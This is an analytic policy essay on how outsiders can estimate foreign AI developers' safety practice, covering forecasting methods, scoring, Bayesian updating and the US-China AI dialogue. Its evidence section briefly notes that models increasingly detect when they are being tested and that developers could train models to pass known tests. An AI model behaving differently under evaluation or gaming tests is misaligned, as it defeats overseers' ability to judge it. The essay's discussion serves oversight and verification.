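The AI+ Initiative and the latest Five-Year Plan suggest that the government puts using AI ahead of building general AI. The State Council wants AI to reach 70% of society and the economy by 2027. Some companies are more ambitious. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its index partly because the company keeps investing in research toward superintelligence. So some Chinese companies seem to be trying to build general AI with state support, but the state does not seem to have organised a national race. Rushing to deploy AI everywhere can also weaken safety, just as the pursuit of growth has led provincial governments to ignore environmental rules.

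Estimates of the gap in ability between Chinese and American models depend on the test. In spring 2026 CAISI judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months older, and that China was falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap. In June, CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the best American models overall and four months behind in cyber abilities. Parrack's later estimate is similar. Chinese safety practice still matters when the American lead is only a few months, but even that lead casts doubt on the claim that one more American safety test would let China win.

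All these figures describe models that the companies have released. American companies keep stronger models in their laboratories, and Chinese companies may too.

### What outsiders cannot see

The largest gap in the evidence concerns internal testing. A Chinese company could run careful tests for biological or cyber dangers and publish nothing, perhaps because the results would alarm its regulators or help its competitors, or it could run no such tests at all. Chinese authorities receive test results when companies register their services, but foreigners do not know whether officials ask privately about catastrophic risks or have ever stopped a release over such risks.

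Outsiders also do not know how well Chinese developers protect unreleased models from theft, or how far they let agents work unsupervised inside the company. The Future of Life Institute could not grade any company, American or Chinese, on its spending to protect model weights.

Military use is even harder to judge. American officials accuse leading Chinese AI companies of ties to the armed forces, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. American companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, so ties alone would not make Chinese companies unusual. Safety depends on whether the Chinese army tests the systems it uses and keeps people in control of them. Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but no inspections check compliance. The developers might not know how the army uses their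 models either, since it can download an open-weight model without telling the company that made it.

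## Which analytic methods have been shown to improve estimates?

Outsiders have only incomplete evidence about how a foreign developer tests its unreleased models. Intelligence agencies have worked with incomplete evidence for decades and teach their analysts many methods for judging it. The agencies adopted most of these methods because they sounded sensible, without first comparing analysts who used them with analysts who didn't. Researchers have since tested several, and some of the simplest did best.

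### Numbers instead of words

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, privately thought that a landing by Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote that phrase expected readers to understand it to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as good odds and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

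Sherman Kent, who later ran the board that wrote the missile gap estimates, ran into the same problem in 1951. His colleagues had agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", but when he asked what they had meant, the odds they gave ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed tying each such phrase to a range of percentages. Some analysts, whom he called "poets", resisted.

American intelligence agencies now have rules for expressing uncertainty. Several estimates, including the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, stated confidence without explaining it, according to the agencies' own National Intelligence University. In 2004, Congress required agencies to express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them, set analytic standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines seven probability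 ranges, including "likely" (55% to 80%) and "almost certain" (95% to 99%).

To measure how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are put in vague words, most researchers use the *Brier score*. They write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, subtract it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 40% forecast scores 0.16. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

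Analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, but a worse 0.25 by saying either 50% or 90%. A single score shows little, because an event correctly given a 90% chance still fails to happen one time in ten, so researchers average many scores.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues used Brier scores to measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when expressed vaguely. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 questions about world events, and rounded each to the midpoint of the range that a given vocabulary of probability terms would have put it in. They then calculated how much worse the average score became. The "superforecasters" were the best 2% of forecasters each year.

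| Vocabulary | Number of bands | Loss for all forecasters | Loss for superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We judge", "we assess" | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven equal bands | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Directive 203 (2015) | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The losses for superforecasters look very large partly because their scores were close to zero. A 2% forecast of an event that does not happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% raises the score to 0.0625.

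For most forecasters, replacing the directive's words with exact percentages would bring only a small gain, while replacing "we judge" would bring a much larger one. But the calculation assumes that readers take each phrase to mean the middle of its band. Printing a number would also prevent misreadings like Kennedy's.

Agencies have been slow to change. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to an article published by the CIA. An analyst writing in The Cipher Brief says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the directive's scale, and thinks the scale is too finely divided for predicting human behaviour. Friedman and colleagues' results count against this, since even untrained volunteers working alone lost a little accuracy when the researchers rounded their forecasts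 to the directive's bands.

### Analysts who kept score

A Canadian intelligence unit asked its analysts to give their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had experts check the outcomes of 1,514 forecasts from 2005 to 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240.

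The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they rated at 75% happened closer to 90% of the time. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on the ones that mattered most to policymakers, so fear of blame may make analysts hedge as well as raise alarms. Mandel and Barnes showed that reading each 75% as 90%, each 25% as 10% and so on would have cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They derived this correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones.

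*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a larger study of 2,013 forecasts, also found good calibration and underconfidence. The smaller study's questions may have been easy, but the larger study found no sign that easy topics were the main explanation.

By contrast, the national security officials Friedman surveyed were overconfident. Statements they thought 90% likely were true less than 60% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The officials answered 30 to 40 quick questions on many subjects, whereas the Canadians wrote considered reports on a region they specialised in.

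Friedman also gave a randomly chosen group of officials a page explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. After reading it for about two minutes, they scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who had not seen it. Lower scores are better, but 0.274 is still worse than the score from always answering 50%.

The same warning would probably have made the Canadian analysts less accurate, because they were already too cautious. For this reason, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises agencies for warning everyone about overconfidence. An agency needs to know which way its own analysts err to choose the right correction, but Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy.

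### Training, teams and pooling

The largest tests of forecasting methods come from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran during the tournament.

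The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news, explained their reasoning and criticised one another's. In the second year, the researchers also put the best forecasters from the first year into teams of their own.

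The table gives average scores for that second year. Mellers and colleagues add the errors on both outcomes, so their scale has twice the range of the one above. A forecaster who always answers 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.50.

| Group | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
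| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks of a question, trained teams' estimates had about 28% less error than those of untrained people working alone. Teamwork helped more than training did. Among people already in teams, training gave no clear advantage at the beginning or end of a question.

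The superforecasters did best by far, but the researchers had selected them for their past accuracy, so the table doesn't show how much of their advantage came from talent and how much from working with other good forecasters. Their continued accuracy does suggest that their first-year success was not luck, because lucky people would have fallen back towards the average. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 tournament participants, found that the more accurate ones tended to score higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

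The project then pooled the forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, and pushed the combined figure away from 50%. One way to do this is to square the odds. If the pooled forecast is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

When several people each estimate a 70% chance, raising their combined estimate above 70% makes sense if they reached that figure for different reasons, because together they hold more evidence than any one of them. If they all relied on the same evidence, raising it only adds false confidence. The American agencies' missile forecasts of 1960 shared one mistaken assumption, so pooling them would not have removed the error.

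### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports what they already believe. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in its favour. American and British government handbooks recommend the method.

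*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested this method, known as ACH, on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day's training in ACH and were told to use it. Every analyst then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 facts about him, how common each fact was in each tribe, and the size of each tribe. Combining the figures correctly gave the most likely tribe a 46% chance and the next 31%.

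Of the 25 analysts using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), 9 chose the right tribe (36%), compared with 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have produced 25%. Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Only five of the trained analysts followed ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe, so the experiment measured the effect of teaching analysts ACH, which may differ from the effect of applying it perfectly. The researchers doubt that a method that did not help on such a tidy problem would help on a messier one.

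ACH gives no guidance on how likely each explanation was to begin with, a weakness that better training in its steps would not fix. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. If 5% of laboratories are reckless, and a news report is three times as likely to appear about a reckless laboratory as about a careful one, then a laboratory with such a report still has only about a 14% chance of being reckless.

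Analysts using ACH also cannot weigh an explanation that nobody has listed. The researchers supplied the four tribes as possible answers, but the analysts who misjudged Iraq in 2002 had to think of the right explanation themselves.

Earlier tests give ACH only slight support. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 24 people in which ACH made those without analytic experience less attached to their first idea, but did not do so for experienced analysts.

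### Devil's advocates and rival teams

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The evidence for this method, and for competitive analysis by rival teams, is usually historical. A case such as Team B can't show what an ordinary review would have concluded if a different panel had challenged it.

A few experiments bear on the idea indirectly. Dhami and colleagues mention a study of nine groups of three students. Every group favoured its initial hypothesis too strongly, and groups whose members started with similar beliefs did so more than the others. In a 1984 experiment, people who had to imagine how they would respond if the evidence pointed the other way were less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked. In the Good Judgment tournament, team members who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate, perhaps because the keenest members both commented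 more and forecast better.

These results support real disagreement and considering the opposite. None of the experiments compared an appointed advocate or a rival panel with ordinary review. An agency could test rival teams by randomly assigning them half of a large set of questions, sending the other half through ordinary review, asking for probabilities on every question, and scoring both halves.

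### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting has improved so quickly that results from 2024 are out of date. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters then scored 0.096 on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions on which lower scores are better, and the general public scored about 0.121. The best language models scored 0.136, or 0.122 if they could see the crowd's forecasts on some questions.

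*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a public forecasting site, for the first time.

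*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20.03. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every program.

In 2025 de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

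Tests on past events can overstate a model's ability, because the outcome may be in its training data. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoided this by testing models on a conflict that began after their training ended. Live contests such as the Metaculus Cup also avoid it, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

AI forecasters therefore probably help on the kinds of geopolitical question used in tournaments. They also make it much cheaper to build a record of scored forecasts, because hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). But Alexander says researchers still need to learn how much AI's skill drops on less conventional questions.

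### Secrets and lies

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with known answers. The tournament's organisers wrote each question so that judges could eventually settle it, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. A question like "Would this laboratory hold back a dangerous model?" may never get an answer, unlike "Will North Korea test a nuclear bomb before March?" Even in the Canadian study, experts could not clearly say what had happened in about 20% of the cases with numerical forecasts, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough.

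The questions that get answered can be a misleading sample. Suppose a foreign laboratory makes 100 safety decisions, 80 careful and 20 careless. Accidents attract attention, so outsiders learn of 15 careless decisions but only 5 careful ones. An analyst who gave each decision a 75% chance of being careless would look perfectly calibrated on the 20 known cases, although only 20% of all the decisions were careless.

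The captured man in the tribe experiment had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could trust every fact, but a real government can plant a false document that every forecaster reads. If the document moves each of five forecasters from 30% to 70%, their average is 70%, and squaring the odds raises it to 84%. Forecasting programs that read the same sources would make the same mistake.

Deciding whether to slow down requires a conditional forecast of what a rival would do if its competitor held back. Alexander lists such forecasts among the tasks on which researchers have yet to establish AI's skill. They are also hard to score, because nobody can check them unless the competitor holds back.

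## How could an analyst estimate a foreign developer's safety practice and keep the estimate calibrated?

An analyst can score forecasts of what a foreign developer will do, and use the results to judge what kind of developer it probably is. To be scorable, the forecasts have to be about actions, because no single event will settle whether a developer is "reckless". The example in this section follows an imaginary company that releases open-weight models and expects to finish a new one in the spring of 2027. All probabilities in the example are illustrative.

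### Questions that will have answers

The useful questions concern moments when caution costs the company something:

- Will the company publish a dangerous-capability evaluation on or before the day it releases its next major model?
- If outside testers report that the model helps with cyberattacks, will the company strengthen its safeguards within 60 days?
- Will the company hold back a finished model for more than three months before the end of 2028, and give safety as the reason?

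Each question needs precisely defined terms. In the question about evaluations, a "major model" could be any model that the company describes as its most capable yet. An "evaluation" would have to give results for at least cyberattacks and biological weapons, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the company releases no major model by the end of 2027, the question is void. The analyst should also choose in advance who will judge the outcome.

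### A starting point

Before looking at the company itself, the analyst needs a base rate for carelessness among comparable developers. Six of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index received a D+ or worse for risk assessment, which gives a rough estimate.

Counting only the three Chinese companies would give 100%, and no later evidence could lower an estimate that starts at certainty. Counting only the five American companies would give 40%. Counting all nine companies is better, because three are too few to support a rate and the nine build similar products under similar commercial pressure. That gives six of nine, or about 67%, but some of the six may test carefully in private, so the example starts lower, at 50%.

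### Two pieces of evidence

Suppose the company publicly signs a safety pledge. The analyst thinks a careful developer would do this 90% of the time and a reckless one 60% of the time, because signing is easy. The analyst also thinks a careful developer would later publish a full evaluation before its release 60% of the time, and a reckless one 10% of the time. The table shows the outcomes for 100 imaginary companies.

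| What the company has done | Careful companies | Reckless companies | Chance that it is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Signed the pledge | 45 | 30 | 40% |
| Signed, then published an evaluation | 27 | 3 | 10% |
| Signed, then published nothing | 18 | 27 | 60% |

The pledge moves the estimate by only ten points because most reckless companies would sign it too. The evaluation moves it much further because few of them would publish one. A signal is strong when reckless developers seldom send it. Expense is only one reason they might not, and it doesn't always deter them. A reckless company hoping for government contracts might pay for a lavish safety conference.

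An analyst's starting estimate matters less when the evidence is strong. If the company published, an analyst who began with a 35% probability that it was reckless would end at about 6%, and one who began at 65% would end at about 17%. If it published nothing, they would end at about 45% and 74%, so they would still disagree about whether it was probably reckless.

Developers will notice which signals impress foreign analysts. Suppose reckless companies learn to produce a convincing evaluation, and 40% of them now publish one. Publication then lowers the estimated probability that a company is reckless only from 40% to 31%, and failure to publish raises it only to 50%. Faking makes both outcomes less informative, so the analyst has to keep reassessing how easily a reckless company could copy each signal.

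The 60% chance that a careful company publishes may be too high for China, where companies seldom publish safety tests. If a careful company there would publish 15% of the time and a reckless one 5%, silence raises the estimated chance of recklessness from 40% to only 43%. An analyst who borrowed the 60% figure from American practice would mistake a local custom for a sign of recklessness.

The same fact can also reach the analyst several times. A company's announcement, a newspaper story and a consultant's briefing may all describe one evaluation. Counting them as three independent evaluations would cut the estimate from 40% to 0.3%, instead of to the 10% that the evidence supports.

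### Writing the estimate down

After the pledge, but before the release, the analyst's report might read:

> 5 December 2026. We think this company is more likely careful than reckless (40% reckless). We see a 4% chance of the worst plausible case, in which it releases an untested model that helps amateurs break into hospital networks. A full evaluation before its next release would lower our estimate of recklessness to about 10%, and a release without one would raise it to about 60%. We will review this on release, or by 1 June 2027.

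If an analyst gives the likely account and the worst case separate probabilities, such as 40% and 4%, a hospital regulator can prepare for the worst case while a minister deciding whether to drop safety tests looks at the likely account.

Writing down beforehand what would change the estimate stops the analyst from explaining away awkward news. It also exposes the common mistake of expecting suspicion to rise whatever the company does. In this example, the company has a 40% chance of publishing, which would lower the estimate to 10%, and a 60% chance of not publishing, which would raise it to 60%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 40%, which is the current estimate. If the analyst expects both outcomes to raise the estimate, either it is already too low or the analyst is misreading the evidence. Team B made this mistake when it grew more worried after finding no new Soviet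 submarine detector.

The date matters because companies revise their safety policies often, and an estimate can be out of date within months.

An analyst should also judge domestic developers by the same standard as foreign ones. If the analyst calls a two-week delay at Z.ai a publicity stunt and a six-week delay at Anthropic caution, the length and cost of the delays should explain the difference. To check for bias, a colleague can remove the names and countries from a set of case files, and the analyst can estimate each company's recklessness before and after they are restored. Any change measures how much the names and countries affect the analyst's estimates, although experienced analysts would recognise some of the companies without them.

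An analyst's estimate of recklessness can be scored indirectly, through the forecasts it implies. The belief that a company is 40% likely to be reckless implies a 40% chance that it will publish, and outsiders can check that forecast with a Brier score. If the analyst made the same forecast about ten companies and only one published, the forecast would look doubtful, because if it were right, one or none would publish only about 5% of the time. The score would not show whether there were more reckless companies than the analyst thought or careful ones published less often. Finding out would require evidence from inside the companies.

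### Who should make the estimate

AI companies know the most about AI safety, but they have a great deal to gain from a particular estimate, as do some government departments. The economists who caught the Air Force's overcount of Soviet bombers worked for an agency that didn't buy bombers. CAISI is less detached than that agency was, because it belongs to the Commerce Department.

Formally independent analysts can still lack independence in practice if all their information comes from one source with a stake in the estimate, as happened when RAND's strategists saw only the Air Force's missile forecasts.

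A better arrangement might be a small permanent unit that answers to a legislature or to several governments, with its budget fixed for several years. It would need access to secret intelligence and staff who read Chinese. Companies would supply evidence but have no vote on the estimate. The unit would publish its questions and definitions before it knew the answers, and members who disagreed would record their own probabilities. Team B's sponsors chose its members for their views, so this unit should choose members by their forecasting records, or by lot from a list of qualified people.

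For each question, the unit could make one estimate from public evidence and another that also used secret evidence, and score both. If the secret version were no more accurate over several dozen questions, ministers would have less reason to defer to officials who say they cannot reveal why they are worried. A Chinese university could ask the same questions about American companies. Comparing its answers with the unit's would soon show where each side was holding the other to a different standard.

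All this would cost far less than a single large training run, but a legislature may not want to pay for estimates that contradict what its members have said publicly. Such a unit would be easiest to set up before anyone knows which party its first findings would embarrass.

### Where new evidence could come from

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
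| Tests of open-weight models | What the released model can do and what it refuses | Unreleased models, and whether the company would hold one back | Train the model to pass well-known tests, or release a tamer version than the one used inside |
| Incident reports | Real failures, and how quickly the company responded | Failures that nobody noticed or reported | Report trivial incidents and hide serious ones |
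| Researchers' exchanges | Whether staff understand the dangers and know how to test for them | What managers decide under pressure | Send the most careful staff and coach them |
| Visits | Equipment, procedures and who has authority to stop a release | Sites and projects off the itinerary | Prepare one laboratory for show |
| Technical verification | The size of a training run, and whether a tested model is the one released | How well the developer tested it | Use computing power that inspectors do not know about |

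Tests of open-weight models are the easiest evidence to get because analysts can run them without anyone's permission. They also make published evaluations harder to fake, since outsiders can rerun the same tests and compare the results. Outsiders can't do this with a closed American model unless its maker cooperates, so Chinese companies that release open weights are easier to check in this respect. Models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes this method less reliable for every developer's models.

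Incident reports can make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. If one laboratory reports nine of its ten serious incidents and another reports three of its thirty, the second looks safer even though it had three times as many incidents. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out that reporting a failure may help every developer, but the company that reports it bears the cost and may show attackers where it is weak. Companies will therefore report too little unless a regulator requires reports or protects those who make them.

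Exchanges between researchers can improve the least certain numbers in the worked example, which estimate how often a careful Chinese developer would publish its tests. A safety engineer from Hangzhou could explain which results the company gives to regulators, which it isn't allowed to publish, and which tests it lacks the staff to run. This also helps distinguish recklessness from ignorance. Sheehan expects technical talks to reveal how well the other side understands a danger, but warns that understanding it does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

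A visit is more informative when the visitors choose what they see. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is reckless, and that 95% of careful companies and 80% of reckless ones would impress visitors on a guided tour. A good impression would then lower the estimate only to 36%. If the visitors picked the laboratory and the staff on the day, perhaps only 40% of reckless companies would pass, while 95% of careful ones still would, and a good impression would lower the estimate to 22%. The Soviet tour of American laboratories in 1972 was closer to a guided tour, while Meselson's fieldwork at Sverdlovsk was closer to a visit where the visitors choose.

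Technical verification means checking a developer's claims with measurements, as arms inspectors do. A developer could record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and inspectors would compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. Inspectors could also estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the electricity a data centre used. An analyst would learn more from these measurements about a developer's capability than about its care. The measurements can also miss computing power rented abroad, which the American government took steps to restrict in November.

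### The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated them as specialised risk management.

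Trump and Xi agreed to try AI talks again when they met in Beijing in May 2026, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead for the United States. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the first meeting to settle little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the meeting took place during trade talks in the United States that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

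At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version. The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

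The announcement left out the details that would make the channel useful as evidence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

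The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would provide new information about safety practice, but China's public summary of the agreement did not mention it.

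It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. When a reporter asked in October when the dialogue would meet and who would attend, China's foreign ministry referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement was between the leaders, and Bessent did not mention a session of the dialogue.

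In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri, the critic of "Regulation Sacrifice", still described the next round on 24 November as set for that month. No published result has come to light since. Officials could easily have met quietly within the trade talks, so the lack of news is only weak evidence that the exchange fell through. It is even weaker evidence of either country's attitude to safety, because governments miss diplomatic dates for many reasons, and this month included a quarrel over chips and a spying scandal around the head of Nvidia.

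Abiri proposed that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An analyst could therefore ask whether the two governments will publish a definition of a reportable incident by the end of March 2027, and whether they will name at least one test that developers in both countries must run.

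If the channel does open, a year without messages might mean that no incidents occurred or that nobody reported them. Independent investigators could help to tell these apart. If they found ten incidents that met the agreed threshold and the channel had carried messages about seven, it would be catching roughly 70% of them, and a year without messages would be some evidence that few or no incidents occurred. An analyst should ignore a year without messages if the channel had carried messages about only one of the ten.

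### Can transparency leak secrets or mislead?

Tests for dangerous abilities are hard to share safely. A detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen may teach the other side how to build a model that can. Sheehan accepts that it is hard to separate help with safety from help with capability, and would judge each exchange by how much it adds to each. He thinks a method that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. When the comparison is unclear, he would have officials discuss their general approach to testing instead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, likewise suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive.

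Even a well-meant safety report can show competitors how capable a model is. People learned about the dangers of GLM-5.3's hacking skills from Z.ai's figures, but competitors could also see how close it was to Anthropic's model. In the formal models of AI races, learning that a race is close can make both sides cut safety. Developers could reduce this problem by giving exact scores to a trusted tester and publishing only which tests they ran, whether the model crossed a limit and what they did about it. But outsiders would have to trust the tester, and a Chinese company is unlikely to trust one run by the American Commerce Department.

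The other worry is that evidence of safety practice may be staged, and each side suspects the other of this. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who supports continued talks, told News Times (*Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race*, 2026) that many Chinese scholars see American safety proposals as a trap to slow China down. They point to Trump's loosening of AI rules at home. Many American scholars and officials believe that China is secretly racing towards superintelligence. Each group can therefore dismiss whatever the other side shows it as staged.

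A company will find it much harder to stage a safety inspection if the visitors choose at random which laboratories to see. Suppose a company has ten laboratories and hides careless work in one. If the company chooses which three to show, visitors will never see the careless one. If the visitors draw three at random each year, they have a 30% chance of finding it on any one visit and a 76% chance of finding it within four visits. The company could move the work between visits, but that would cost money and more employees would have to know about it.

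A developer that wanted to mislead analysts about its safety practice would have to keep several kinds of evidence consistent. It might coach a few engineers for a conference, but their account would also have to match the released model's behaviour, the incidents foreign victims had reported and what former staff said. The Soviet Union kept up this kind of deception about its biological weapons for years, helped by closed laboratories and a treaty without inspections. AI companies that publish their models and sell their services abroad would find it harder, although their secret military work might be as well hidden as the Soviet programme was.

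Governments can also misuse the talks. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for American chips, because he doubts that a half-hearted concession would make anything safer. A safety measure that a company adopts to win a trade concession is weak evidence that the company would keep it once the concession was secure, so an analyst should barely change the estimate until somebody sees the company follow the measure when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.
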